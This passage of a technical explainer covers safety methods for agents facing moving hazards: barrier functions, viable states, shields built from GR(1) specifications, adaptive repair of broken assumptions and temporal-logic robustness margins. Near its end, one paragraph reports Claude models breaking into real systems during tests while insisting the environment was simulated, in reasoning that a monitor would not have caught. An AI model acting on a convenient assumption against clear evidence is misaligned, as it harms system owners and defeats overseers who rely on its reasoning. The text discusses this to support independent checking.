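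Designers often start from simpler functions, each of which gets some states wrong. *SC3BF* (Kashiri and Yazıcıoğlu, 2026) reviews the options for vehicles. A barrier based only on distance cannot make a vehicle brake, because the acceleration does not appear in its condition. Braking changes the speed first and the distance only afterward. Adding the braking distance fixes this but ignores steering, so the barrier rejects states from which the vehicle could steer past the obstacle. A third type forbids every velocity that points at the obstacle, even when the vehicle is slow or far away. *SC3BF* relaxes this third type by letting the vehicle approach at a rate that grows with its speed and its distance from the obstacle. The paper proves that, for one obstacle moving at constant velocity, the vehicle always has an action that satisfies these conditions, and that it never collides if it takes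 such actions.

### When one safe set replaces another

Each time a robot updates its estimate of the hazard, it also replaces its safe set. The robot can still get caught by the hazard even if every set is correct for the estimate used to compute it.

For example, suppose a controller in the corridor computes its safe set at each step as if the fire had stopped spreading. The set is cells 0 to 7 at time 5, cells 0 to 5 at time 6, and cells 0 to 3 at time 7. If the fire really had stopped, each set would be safe, because an agent anywhere in it could stay where it is forever. But an agent in cell 5 at time 6 can get only as far as cell 4 by time 7, which is outside the new set. These sets fail the second condition in the definition of *S*ₜ, which requires that from every state in one set, some action leads into the next.

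The same problem affects model predictive control, in which a controller plans a short movement, carries out the first action and then plans again. To avoid dead ends, the designer can require every plan to finish in a safe set. If that set is fixed, a controller that starts with a valid plan will always have another, because it can drop the action it has just carried out and add one at the end that keeps the robot in the safe set. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility.

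This argument fails when the hazard moves, because the old plan ended in the old safe set and the new plan has to end in the new one. Derajić states that it is no longer enough for each set to be safe, and that recursive feasibility also requires a condition linking successive sets. If the hazard follows a known timetable, the backward calculation satisfies this condition automatically, but if the sets come from forecasts that the robot keeps revising, any revision may violate it.

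A sudden change is worse because *h* jumps when a new obstacle comes into view, and ∂*h*/∂*t* does not exist at that instant. The robot may have satisfied the barrier condition at every moment up to the jump, but that condition did not account for the new obstacle. Derajić therefore requires the robot's state to lie in the new safe set when it replaces the old one, and notes that nothing the robot did under the old set can guarantee this.

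What can help is seeing far enough. For a robot and obstacles that both move, Derajić derives the condition

*ρ* − (*v* + *v*ₒ)Δ*t* > *R* + *β*

The detection range is *ρ*, the top speeds of the robot and obstacle are *v* and *v*ₒ, and Δ*t* is the time between updates. A collision occurs at distance *R*, and the region of inevitable collision extends *β* beyond that. If the condition holds, and obstacles appear only at the edge of the detection range, the robot can avoid each new obstacle when it first sees it. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van violates the requirement that obstacles appear only at the edge. Even when both requirements are met, the robot may be unable to avoid the new obstacle and the old ones together.

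### A robot among faster obstacles

Derajić tested how much a simulated robot benefits from planning with viable states instead of free ones. The robot had a top speed of 0.5 m/s and had to travel 15 m while six cylinders moved around it at 1 m/s. Because its model allowed it to stop instantly, every free state would have been viable among stationary obstacles. All the difficulty came from obstacles moving twice as fast as the robot.

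The planners differed only in their rules for avoiding collisions. One kept the robot clear of the obstacles' predicted positions during the plan. Another also limited how quickly the distance to them could shrink, as a barrier function does, and a third excluded velocities that would lead to a collision. Derajić's planner required each plan to end in a state from which the robot could still avoid the obstacles. A neural network trained on 40,000 solved Hamilton-Jacobi problems estimated this set of states. The estimate can wrongly include states from which escape is impossible, but by design it never includes the obstacles' predicted positions.

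Each planner faced the same 100 random scenarios. A run succeeded if the robot reached the goal in time without a collision. Derajić also ran ten trials per planner on a real delivery robot, with pedestrians who crossed its path faster than it could drive.

| What the planner enforces | Simulation, 0.5 s plans | Simulation, 3 s plans | Real robot, 1 s plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 33% | 74% | 4 of 10 |
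| Distance and how fast it shrinks | 44% | 80% | 7 of 10 |
| Velocities that avoid collision | about 66% | about 66% | 7 of 10 |
| A viable state at the end of the plan | 76% | 82% | 10 of 10 |

With half-second plans, the viability requirement more than doubled the success rate compared with distance alone. With three-second plans, its advantage shrank to 8 percentage points over distance alone and 2 points over the second planner. Long plans reveal many dead ends without the requirement, so it helps most when the agent cannot look far ahead. The results on the real robot point the same way but are less certain. If two equally reliable planners had three failures between them in 20 trials, one particular planner would have all three about one time in ten.

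Although these planners are not reinforcement learning agents, a learned policy driving the same robot would have the same set of viable states. A penalty based on distance alone gives that policy the same incomplete information that the first planner had.

Even the best planner failed in about a fifth of the simulated runs. All the planners assumed that obstacles move at constant velocity, but they turned round whenever they left the test area. Derajić names this mismatch and the obstacles' speed as possible causes of the failures but doesn't separate their effects.

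### Several hazards at once

An agent may be able to escape either of two hazards alone but not both together. If fires approach from both ends of a corridor, running from one takes the agent toward the other. A method that checks hazards one at a time would wrongly classify the agent's position as viable. To classify it correctly, the designer has to solve for all the hazards together, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of hazards.

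Derajić tried both approaches. The planner described above uses the joint version, which took about 20 hours to compute the Hamilton-Jacobi solutions and 15 hours to train. A later method solves the problem for one robot and one pedestrian, which takes about ten seconds plus a few minutes of training. It then combines the values for all the pedestrians in view with a smooth approximation to their minimum. The approximation errs toward caution because it is never higher than the true minimum, and with 15 pedestrians it could be up to about 0.7 m lower. This margin does not correct for cases where one pedestrian blocks the robot's escape from another.

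In simulated crowds of 5, 10 and 15 pedestrians who made no effort to avoid the robot, the second method succeeded in about 95%, 92% and 82% of runs. In the densest crowd, the best of the other planners tested, which included a retrained version of the joint planner, succeeded in 64%. Checking hazards separately is therefore not necessarily worse in practice, although the comparison also changed how often the robot corrected its movements. Kashiri and Yazıcıoğlu found a steeper decline with their barrier function. Their simulated vehicle reached its goal in 92% of runs among 20 moving obstacles, 67% among 50 and 27% among 100, compared with 84%, 48% and 17% for the strongest older method. They counted a run as a failure if the vehicle collided, took too long, or had no action that satisfied all the conditions at once. Their proof covers only one obstacle.

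Derajić suggests three explanations for the failures in dense crowds. Several pedestrians may together have closed off every escape route. Some may have come into view too late, since the robot detected them only within 3.3 m. When someone walked straight at the robot, the region of inevitable collision extended several metres in front of it. Finally, the method assumed that pedestrians turn at no more than 0.35 radians (about 20 degrees) per second, and some turned faster.

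## Assumptions about the environment built into a safety specification

Which cells in the corridor are viable depends on how far the fire can advance in one step. A limit on that distance is an environment assumption, meaning a statement about how the surroundings behave. Every shield depends on such assumptions, and if one is false, a shield that works as designed can still let the agent walk into the fire.

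### Computing a shield as a game

Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield by solving a game between the agent and its environment. In each round, the environment makes a move, such as advancing the fire, and the agent responds with an action. The agent loses if it enters an unsafe state. Treating the fire as an opponent makes the shield protect against the worst way the fire could spread.

The winning region is the set of states that are viable even under the hazard's worst possible behavior. To find it, the computer starts with all the safe states and repeatedly removes any state where the environment can make a move after which no action returns the agent to the remaining set. The shield permits only actions that keep the agent in this region.

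The computer needs a list of the moves the environment can make. Alshiekh and colleagues accept a coarse model without exact probabilities, as long as it includes everything the real environment might do. An environment assumption shortens the list. The table shows the effect in the corridor when the designer knows the fire will start in cell 8 at time 5 but has to assume its top speed.

| Assumed top speed of the fire | Winning cells at time 5 | Step from cell 4 to cell 5 at time 4 |
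|---|---|---|
| 1 cell per step | 0 to 7 | permitted |
| 2 cells per step | 0 to 4 | blocked |
| 3 cells per step | 0 to 3 | blocked |
| No limit | 0 and 1 | blocked |

Stronger assumptions give the agent more freedom, so designers have a reason to assume too much. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) warn in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* that engineers may choose assumptions mainly because they make a controller possible, rather than because they describe the real environment.

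### Specifications of the form "assumptions imply guarantees"

Many specifications state their assumptions explicitly. A common format is GR(1) (Generalized Reactivity of rank 1), a restricted part of linear temporal logic. The time needed to compute a controller from a GR(1) specification grows polynomially with the size of the game between the controller and its environment, whereas for full linear temporal logic it can grow doubly exponentially with the formula's length.

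A GR(1) specification has the form

(*θ*ᵉ ∧ G *ρ*ᵉ ∧ GF *J*ᵉ) → (*θ*ˢ ∧ G *ρ*ˢ ∧ GF *J*ˢ)

The left side contains the assumptions about the environment (e), and the right side contains the guarantees that the system (s), here the agent, must provide. GF *J* means that *J* is true at infinitely many steps. Either side can have several conditions of each kind. Suppose the agent in the corridor has to keep returning to cell 8 while fires come and go.

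| Part | Example of an assumption | Example of a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Starting condition *θ* | Nothing is burning at the start | The agent starts in cell 0 |
| Safety rule G *ρ* | The front never advances more than one cell per step | The agent is never in a burning cell |
| Recurring goal GF *J* | Again and again, the corridor is clear for long enough to cross it | Again and again, the agent is in cell 8 |

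A specification is realizable if the agent has a strategy that makes the whole formula true whatever the environment does. Without the third assumption, this example is unrealizable, because the fire could block the corridor forever. When a specification is unrealizable, the environment has a counter-strategy, which is a strategy that makes the formula false whatever the agent does. Engineers use counter-strategies to find which assumption is missing or which guarantee is too strong.

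### How the formula can hold while the agent does harm

In logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false.

| | Assumptions true | Assumptions false |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees kept | Formula true | Formula true |
| Guarantees broken | Formula false | Formula true |

Once an assumption is false, the formula is true no matter what the agent does, which logicians call vacuous truth. An assumption that begins with "always" stays false for the rest of the episode after a single exception. For example, if the formula assumes that a fire always advances at most one cell per step, then after one two-cell advance the agent can satisfy the formula without satisfying G ¬hazard.

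Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, illustrate the problem with a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. When the 101st arrives, the system may stop serving every plane and still satisfy its specification. They add that a computer searching for a small or efficient controller may use this freedom, since any behaviour is acceptable once the assumption is broken.

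*Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (Maoz and Ringert, 2016) describes a controller generated for a physical toy forklift that had to carry cargo without running into obstacles. The specification assumed that the forklift would meet at most two low obstacles between stations. When an obstacle was at the edge of the distance sensor's range, the readings flickered and were counted as more than two obstacles. This violated the assumption even though no new obstacle had appeared. The avoidance rule no longer applied, and the forklift kept driving forward without stopping at obstacles.

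An agent can also make an assumption false. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a robot that shares a six-cell maze with a moving obstacle. The robot has to keep visiting two corners, on the assumption that the obstacle keeps visiting two others. A standard tool produced a strategy in which the robot parks permanently where the obstacle needs to go. The robot never finishes its task, but it still satisfies the specification, which requires the task only if the obstacle keeps visiting its corners. The paper rules out such strategies by requiring the agent always to leave the environment a way to meet the recurring assumptions.

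GR(1) tools already solve part of this problem. As Bloem and colleagues explain, the agent must keep its safety guarantees at least until a safety assumption fails, so it cannot justify entering a hazard now by expecting an assumption to fail later. But this rule provides no protection after the failure, which is when a changed hazard causes harm.

Bloem and colleagues propose that, even if an assumption has failed, a run in which the agent keeps its guarantees should rank above one in which it doesn't. They also review methods that let a controller tolerate a limited number of violations if it has time to recover between them. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes a tool that lets engineers inspect the states that count as winning only because an assumption fails there. None of these approaches covers every unexpected change in the environment, and Bloem and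 colleagues note that methods for tolerating violations only enlarge the set of environments a controller can handle.

### A pump in a mine

Georgescu and colleagues tested how reinforcement learning agents behave when an assumption fails. They used Minepump, a standard problem in which a controller switches a pump on and off to keep a mine from flooding. Running the pump in methane could cause an explosion. Its specification has two guarantees and two assumptions.

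| Role | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee 1 | G(highwater → X pump) | If the water is high, the pump is on at the next step |
| Guarantee 2 | G(methane → X ¬pump) | If there is methane, the pump is off at the next step |
| Assumption 1 | G((Y pump ∧ pump) → X ¬highwater) | Two steps of pumping in a row clear high water |
| Assumption 2 | G(¬highwater ∨ ¬methane) | High water and methane never occur together |

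(Y *p* means that *p* was true at the previous step.) Guarantee 2 is the avoidance rule, and its hazard region consists of the states in which the pump is on one step after methane. The shield computed from this specification permits the following:

| High water | Methane | Pump at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | On or off |
| Yes | No | On |
| No | Yes | Off |
| Yes | Yes | Assumed never to happen |

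If the last case happens, no action satisfies both guarantees. Assumption 2 is then false for the rest of the episode, and the formula would be true even if the pump ran in methane at every later step.

The simulated mine was partly random. Water flowed in at 0, 0.5 or 2 units per step, the pump removed 6 units per step, and a water level above 10 counted as high. The agent received penalties for using electricity, at a price that varied between 1 and 4, for switching the pump, and for high water. High water and methane never occurred together during training, but could during the evaluation. Each agent trained for 200,000 steps, and Georgescu and colleagues averaged the results over ten random seeds.

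The table includes two constrained algorithms discussed earlier, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. The agents in the middle rows use DQN, a learning algorithm. Success is the share of episodes that satisfied both guarantees, with guarantee 1 changed to require pumping only if there is no methane.

| Controller | Success in training | Success in evaluation | Reward in evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original rules | 1.00 | 0.00 | −821 |
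| Fixed controller, repaired rules | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1,018 |
| DQN without a shield | 0.00 | 0.00 | −672 |
| DQN with a static shield for both guarantees | 1.00 | 0.00 | −747 |
| DQN with the adaptive shield | 1.00 | 1.00 | −765 |
| CPO | 1.00 | 0.01 | −780 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1.00 | 0.01 | −691 |

The static shield, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian all had perfect records in training, so there was no sign in training that they would fail almost every time in the evaluation. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had never encountered the dangerous combination in training.

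When no action satisfied both guarantees, the static shield let the agent take any action. The agents spent about 99% of their time in the winning region, but in every evaluation episode they broke the methane rule during the remaining 1%.

This outcome depended heavily on what the shield did when it had no permitted action. If its fallback had been to leave the pump off, it would have satisfied the repaired rules without repairing anything. The results for the fixed controller with the repaired rules show that a designer who anticipates the conflict doesn't need online repair to be safe. That controller earned a poor reward mostly because its fixed strategy ignores electricity prices. The adaptive shield is useful when nobody has anticipated the conflict.

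### Repairing the specification step by step

The adaptive shield starts out the same as the static one. A separate component, the environment checker, compares what happens with the assumptions at every step. When one fails, the system pauses the agent and repairs the specification. The method follows Buckworth, Alrajeh and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting specifications for reactive controllers*, who weaken the assumptions first and the goals only if necessary. In Minepump it works like this:

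1. **Record the violation.** The checker observes high water and methane together and passes on the sequence of states that led there.
2. **Weaken the assumptions.** A program that learns logical rules from examples looks for weaker assumptions that allow this sequence. The simplest option is to delete assumption 2.
3. **Check whether the guarantees are still realizable.** They are not, because the environment can now produce high water and methane together, and the two guarantees then require opposite actions. If they had been realizable, the computer would have kept them and gone straight to step 5.
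4. **Weaken the guarantees.** The computer works out a counter-strategy, and the learning program looks for weaker guarantees that this counter-strategy does not defeat. It may have to repeat this several times. Here guarantee 1 becomes G((highwater ∧ ¬methane) → X pump).
5. **Compute a new shield.** The agent continues under the new rules.

Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired specification allows for the observed violation and is realizable, and that the repair never makes an assumption or guarantee stricter. The repair can therefore only maintain or reduce protection, and the procedure has no step that restores the original rule if the violation turns out to be a sensor error. A flickering sensor like the forklift's could cause an adaptive system to lose one of its guarantees permanently.

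If high water must always clear eventually, even the repaired rules need a further assumption, because methane could last forever and the pump could then never run. Georgescu and colleagues therefore assume that two steps in a row without methane occur infinitely often. No checker can detect that this assumption has failed, because two such steps might still come later. It can only warn after a long wait.

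### Oxygen that starts to run out faster

The second test more closely resembles a case where the hazard changes during an episode. In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers and must return to the surface before its oxygen runs out. The specification describes an oxygen tank of 64 units, a maximum depth of 92, and vertical movement of 4 units per step. It assumes each step under water uses one unit of oxygen. In the evaluation, the submarine began to use two units per step once its oxygen fell to 48.

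The original shield then waits too long to make the submarine surface. The submarine needs 23 steps to surface from maximum depth, so the shield lets it stay there until it has 24 units of oxygen left. At the faster rate, those units last only 12 steps, enough to get about half the way up. The same combination of depth and oxygen that was viable under the assumed rate now leads inevitably to failure.

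Georgescu and colleagues trained each agent for 10 million steps with five seeds. The shielded agents learned with PPO. Success here means only that the oxygen never ran out.

| Controller | Reward in training | Reward in evaluation | Success in evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the original shield | 224.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PPO with a shield repaired in advance | 261.77 | 75.60 | 1.00 |
| PPO with the adaptive shield | 224.58 | 58.80 | 1.00 |
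| CPO | 20.00 | 20.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 20.13 | 22.45 | 1.00 |

All five agents were perfectly safe in training. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian also stayed safe in the evaluation, unlike in Minepump, even though they had no shield and did not detect that any assumption had failed. Georgescu and colleagues attribute this to very cautious policies, which earned less than a tenth as much reward in training as the agent with the adaptive shield. An agent that always keeps plenty of oxygen in reserve can survive a change it does not detect. In Minepump, no action is cautious with respect to both rules, because one requires pumping and the other forbids it.

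The reward gap between the adaptive agent and the cautious agents narrowed after the change, because the adaptive agent's reward fell by about three quarters while the cautious agents' reward did not fall. The adaptive agent still averaged more than twice the reward of the cautious agents, but the size of this advantage is uncertain, with only five seeds and a standard error of 20.42.

The repair left the oxygen rule unchanged and dropped some of the rescue goals. According to its log, it first deleted the assumption that the rate would not change at that point. The goals were then no longer realizable, so it deleted those of rescuing divers at the two deepest of four levels. The specification assumes that the faster rate never ends once triggered, so even a full tank lasts only 32 steps. That is too few for the round trips to the two deepest levels, which take 34 and 46 steps, but enough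 for the next level up, which takes 22.

### Noticing a false assumption in time

In the Seaquest test, the rate of oxygen use doubled when the submarine had 48 units left. Surfacing from maximum depth at the faster rate takes 46 units, so the submarine could still escape from any depth. If the rate had doubled at 40 units instead, a submarine at maximum depth would have run out of oxygen however well the system repaired its specification.

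Without that margin, the shield can fail to protect the agent in the corridor. Suppose the shield assumes that the fire advances one cell per step, but the real fire advances two. At time 4, the shield permits the step from cell 4 to cell 5. At time 5, the fire appears in cell 8, as expected. A checker cannot detect that the assumption is false until time 6, when the front is in cell 6 instead of cell 7. By then the agent is either burning or in a cell it can no longer escape.

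Georgescu and colleagues prove that the new winning region always contains the agent's current state. This does not guarantee safety for an agent that is already trapped. One possible repair is to assume that the fire jumps two cells only this once, but the next step will violate that assumption. If the new assumptions instead allow for the fire's real speed, only weakening G ¬hazard itself can make the specification realizable.

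Pausing the agent also works better in a simulation than in a real mine, where the water keeps rising during the repair. Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that the repeated learning and checking can become a bottleneck for large specifications or frequent repairs.

An assumption can also be false from the start. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The hazard did not change during these tests, but they are relevant because permission to attack depended on an assumption, and the models handled the evidence against it badly. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated despite clear signs that they were real. When Anthropic reran parts of the test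 with stronger signs, the model stopped only once the evidence was unambiguous. A monitor that reads the models' reasoning would have missed this case, because the reasoning convincingly described a simulation. This is a good reason to check assumptions with a component that does not rely on the agent's own account, such as the environment checker in Minepump.

### Is a repaired rule still the same rule?

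One objection to these results is that the adaptive shield gets its perfect score under rules that it changed. In Minepump, success means satisfying the repaired guarantees. Under the original guarantees, every controller would fail any episode in which high water and methane occurred together.

The score of 1.00 partly reflects a human decision. Without assumption 2, weakening either guarantee makes the specification realizable. Georgescu and colleagues chose to weaken the pumping rule on the grounds that running the pump in methane is highly dangerous. If they had considered flooding worse and weakened the methane rule, the same proofs would apply, and a controller that pumped through the methane would have scored as a success. The repaired rule is still sensible, and scoring against an impossible rule would not be informative.

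The weaker pumping rule has its own risk, because the mine can flood while methane is present. Methane in the simulation lasts four steps on average, and at the highest rate of inflow the water rises by 8 units in that time, enough to go from the high-water mark of 10 to the simulated maximum of 18. The agent receives a penalty for this in the simulation, but flooding a real mine could endanger people.

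In Seaquest, the score does not depend on the diver goals. Georgescu and colleagues explain that the shield can keep such goals achievable but cannot force the agent to pursue them. Deleting two of the goals therefore had no effect on the success rate. They describe the repair as minimal weakening, but the repair log lists both goals as removed.

Georgescu and colleagues are more explicit about these problems in their follow-up paper. They note that replacing all the assumptions and guarantees with "true" is always a valid but useless repair. They also give an example in which Buckworth and colleagues' method weakened more than it had to. An arbiter grants two devices access to a shared connection, on the assumption that nobody ever locks it. When somebody locked it, the method deleted this assumption and the rule against granting access while the connection is locked. It could have kept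 every guarantee by assuming instead that the connection always becomes unlocked again eventually.

The newer method searches for such repairs, and in the case studies it found some that preserve all the original guarantees, which partly answers the objection. However, a guarantee that depends on a new assumption is only as reliable as that assumption. When repairs offer equally strong guarantees, the follow-up paper's method selects the strongest assumptions that fit what has happened so far. For a spreading fire, this means assuming the smallest change that explains the last step, which prepares the agent poorly for the next step.

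In *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*, Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024) give the robot new abilities instead of weakening its task. In their example, a robot must get from an assembly area to a loading area without entering any region that contains an obstacle. It has one route, through an aisle, and assumes that the obstacle will stay in a parallel walkway. When the obstacle moves into the aisle, the system drops this assumption but keeps the avoidance rule, and creates a new movement through the walkway, which is now free. If no new ability would make the task achievable, the procedure reports that it cannot recover.

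### Who should authorise a weaker rule

Georgescu and colleagues present automatic repair as an advantage of the adaptive shield, since no one has to rewrite the specification by hand. The follow-up paper uses Minepump to show why automatic repair is not enough. The formulas don't specify whether an explosion is worse than a flood, so the paper recommends keeping both repairs and leaving the choice to a "domain-aware stakeholder". This choice will matter more as other tools take over drafting repairs. *INPROVF* (2025), for example, uses large language models to repair robot controllers after an assumption fails.

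Whether a repair needs human approval should depend on what it changes. If it only weakens an assumption, the shield has to allow for more moves by the environment, so the winning region stays the same or shrinks and the shield becomes more cautious. A system can reasonably make this change on its own, since the main risk is lost performance. Giving up part of the task is a bigger step. Abandoning the deepest divers hardly matters in a submarine game, but in a real rescue the person in charge would want to make that decision. Weakening the avoidance rule removes some of the protection the shield exists to provide, so a repair program should not be able to do it without approval.

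Asking a person at that moment is not always practical. The agent may have only a step or two to act, and the person may be wrong, like the remote assistant who wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals. It is safer for the people responsible for the system to decide before it runs which guarantees a repair must never change, which of the others to relax first, and what the agent should do if even the protected guarantees conflict. For the mine, that fallback could be to leave the pump off and evacuate.

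## Writing temporal rules for hazards that move

A fallback such as "leave the pump off and evacuate" needs a deadline, and plain linear temporal logic has no convenient way to set one. It also evaluates a rule only as true or false, so passing a hazard with 5 cm to spare gives the same result as passing it with 5 m. Signal temporal logic adds time limits and measured quantities. G[*a*,*b*] *p* means that *p* is true at every moment from *a* to *b* time units from now, and F[*a*,*b*] *p* means that *p* is true at some moment in that interval. Here *p* can be an inequality, such as "the speed is below 2 m/s".

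In this language, the avoidance rule for a moving hazard is

G[0,*T*] (distance(*x*ₜ, *H*ₜ) ≥ *r*)

Here *x*ₜ is the agent's position at time *t*, *H*ₜ is the set of positions that the hazard occupies at time *t*, and *r* is the required clearance. The subscript on *H* means that the rule uses the hazard's current positions. Replacing *H*ₜ with *H*₀ would fix the hazard at its starting positions, like the fixed labels on the floor plan.

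### How far a run is from breaking the rule

The spatial robustness margin of a run is the smallest amount by which the agent exceeds the required clearance:

*ρ* = min over *t* from 0 to *T* of [distance(*x*ₜ, *H*ₜ) − *r*]

Suppose the distances at four steps are 4, 3, 1.5 and 2, and *r* is 1. Subtracting *r* from each distance gives 3, 2, 0.5 and 1, and the margin is the smallest of these, 0.5. If the distance measurements were all wrong by less than 0.5, the agent would still have kept the rule. A negative margin means the agent broke the rule, and its size shows by how much.

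Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, proposed graded verdicts of this kind for temporal logic. The margin of a longer formula comes from the margins of its parts. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" and "always" take the smallest value, and "or" and "eventually" take the largest. The margin for avoiding two hazards is therefore the smaller of their two margins. The Hamilton-Jacobi value of a state, described earlier, is the largest margin that any path from that state can achieve.

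### How early or late events can be

An agent can stay far from a hazard throughout a run and still depend on precise timing to avoid it. Suppose the agent occupies a crossing from step 6 to step 8, and a hazard passes through it from step 12 to step 14. They are far apart the whole time. The table shows how much the timing can change before they meet.

| What changes | Largest change that is still safe |
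|---|---|
| Agent and hazard both shift by the same amount | No limit |
| Only the hazard comes early | 3 steps |
| The hazard comes early and the agent runs late by the same amount | 1 step each |

The time robustness of a run is the largest timing error that cannot change whether the run satisfies the rule. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) introduced it. *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) separated a synchronous version, in which all parts of the run shift by the same amount, from an asynchronous version, in which they can shift by different amounts. The paper shows that synchronous robustness is never smaller than asynchronous robustness and is easier to compute. But the synchronous version is the wrong one for moving hazards, because a delay to the agent need not delay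 the hazard. The difference can be large. In an example from *Temporal Robustness of Stochastic Signals* (2022), two signals had to stay close to each other during a fixed period, and the time robustness was 12 steps if they shifted together but only 3 if they shifted separately.

Margins can also differ by direction. *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2023) defines a margin that covers shifts both ways, such as a pedestrian arriving earlier or later than a robot expects. For a single statement *p* at step *t*, the margin is the largest *d* for which *p* has the same truth value at every step from *t* − *d* to *t* + *d*, with a minus sign if *p* is false. Longer formulas combine these margins in the same way they combine margins in distance.

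In the crossing example, the rule is that at every step, either the agent or the hazard is outside the crossing. At step 10, the agent has been outside only since step 9, and the hazard will be outside only until step 11, so each statement has a margin of 1. "Or" takes the larger of the two margins, which is also 1. The margin is larger at every other step, so the whole run has a margin of 1, as in the last row of the table. Rodionova and colleagues prove that shifting the timing of each statement by up to the margin, in either direction, never changes whether the run satisfies the rule.

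Their main test shows why a plan's tolerance for running both early and late matters. A simulated vehicle had to be in zone A at some step from 10 to 14 and in zone B at some step from 19 to 23. The plan with the largest two-way margin could run up to 4 steps early or late. A plan optimised only for running early could run up to 10 steps early, but it reached zone B at step 23, the last permitted step, so any delay would have broken the rule.

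Rodionova and colleagues compute such plans from a known linear model of the vehicle. In *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained agents to do something similar without a model. Their agents' states included the last few positions, because you can't tell from one position whether the agent could have been delayed and still succeeded. The table gives results from 1,000 simulated runs of each task.

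| Task | Completed | Would also have tolerated a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a storage area and stay for two steps, all within 14 steps | 96.7% | 96.3% (two steps) |
| Visit two loading stations every three steps | 64.8% | 55.0% (one step) |

These tasks involve places to reach rather than hazards to avoid. The delays are hypothetical, since Wang and colleagues calculated each run's tolerance for delay afterwards. They considered only delays, not hazards that arrive early.

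A margin is hard to turn into a reward because it is a minimum over the whole run, while a learning algorithm adds up rewards step by step. For an "always" rule, Wang and colleagues therefore give the agent a reward of −*e*^(−*βm*) at each step, with *β* = 50. In one version, *m* is 1 if the recent steps meet the requirement with enough time to spare and 0 otherwise. The reward is then practically 0 for a good step and −1 for a bad one. Training therefore minimises the average number of bad steps, and this objective has the same weakness as a limit on average cost.

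If *m* is instead a margin in distance, a breach of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 150, and a breach of 0.2 gives about 22,000. The worst step then dominates the total, as it should when the total stands in for a minimum. But such steep penalties can slow learning, and the result is still an average over episodes.

### Hazards that open and close

Time limits make it possible to write rules for hazards that come and go. In the table, W is a weaker form of "until": *p* W *q* is true if *p* holds until *q* happens, or if *p* holds forever. (The ordinary "until" would count the agent as breaking the rule if the all-clear never came, even if it stayed out.)

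| Situation | Rule |
|---|---|
| A drawbridge is open from step 20 to step 30 | G[20,30] ¬bridge |
| The drawbridge opens 5 steps after a warning and closes 10 steps later | G(warning → G[5,15] ¬bridge) |
| An area is closed from an alarm until the all-clear | G(alarm → (¬area W clear)) |
| The agent must reach a refuge within 8 steps of an alarm | G(alarm → F[0,8] refuge) |

Small differences between formulas can change which behavior they allow. A designer might write the drawbridge rule as G(warning → F[0,5] G[0,10] ¬bridge), which means that within 5 steps of a warning, the agent must start a period of 10 steps off the bridge. An agent could satisfy this formula by leaving 2 steps after the warning and returning at step 13, even if the drawbridge is still open.

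The rule for the closed area has a different flaw. If the agent is inside when the alarm sounds, it immediately breaks the rule, whatever it does next. The designer can give the agent time to leave, as the drawbridge rule does, but only if the area stays safe for that long. Otherwise the agent has to stay out whenever an alarm is possible.

Rules triggered by an event have time margins too. *Time Robustness for Point-Based Semantics of Metric Interval Temporal Logic* (Silvetti, Compagnucci and colleagues, 2026) defines them for logs of timestamped events. Its example is G(request → F[10,20] response), which requires a response between 10 and 20 time units after each request. If the request comes at time 5, the response must come between times 15 and 25. A response at time 16 has a margin of 1, one at time 22 has a margin of 3, and one at time 20, the middle of the window, has a margin of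 5. Shifts in the event times that add up to less than the margin cannot change whether the log satisfies the rule.

Silvetti and colleagues tested whether the margin predicts how well a run tolerates random timing errors. They took three drone flights that satisfied a set of timed rules with margins of 5, 3 and 1, and added random errors with a standard deviation of 2 time units to the time of every event. The rules still held in 86%, 79% and 44% of trials, respectively.

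*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications* (Krasowski, Akella and colleagues, 2022) applies a triggered rule to a moving obstacle. If the obstacle is ahead of the robot and their projected paths come within 0.4 m in the next second, the robot must turn to a prescribed side until it is driving at right angles to its original route. Ships follow rules of this type, which make them predictable to each other. The learning agent could make only small changes to the commands of an existing safe controller. It followed the rule in all 50 randomly chosen test runs. This gives 92.3% confidence that it does so in at least 95% of runs, because an agent that complied less often would pass all 50 less than 7.7% of the time.

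This rule prescribes a manoeuvre and does not mention collisions. The projection assumes that the obstacle keeps its speed and heading, so an obstacle that turns could hit a robot that followed the rule. The 95% figure also applies only while obstacles behave as they did in the test runs.

A learning agent needs extra information to follow a rule with deadlines, because the right action depends on how much time has passed since the warning. In *Reinforcement learning with timed constraints for robotics motion planning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) translate timed rules into an automaton, a small machine that tracks which parts of the rule the agent has completed and whether it is still on time. The agent observes the automaton's state along with its other inputs. On a 10-by-10 grid with unreliable movement and position readings, the agent visited two places within their time windows in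 about 90% of trials. The method uses a single clock for the whole task, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a limitation when windows overlap. Warnings that can come at any time would cause this difficulty, since each one starts a new countdown.

### A hazard with a known top speed

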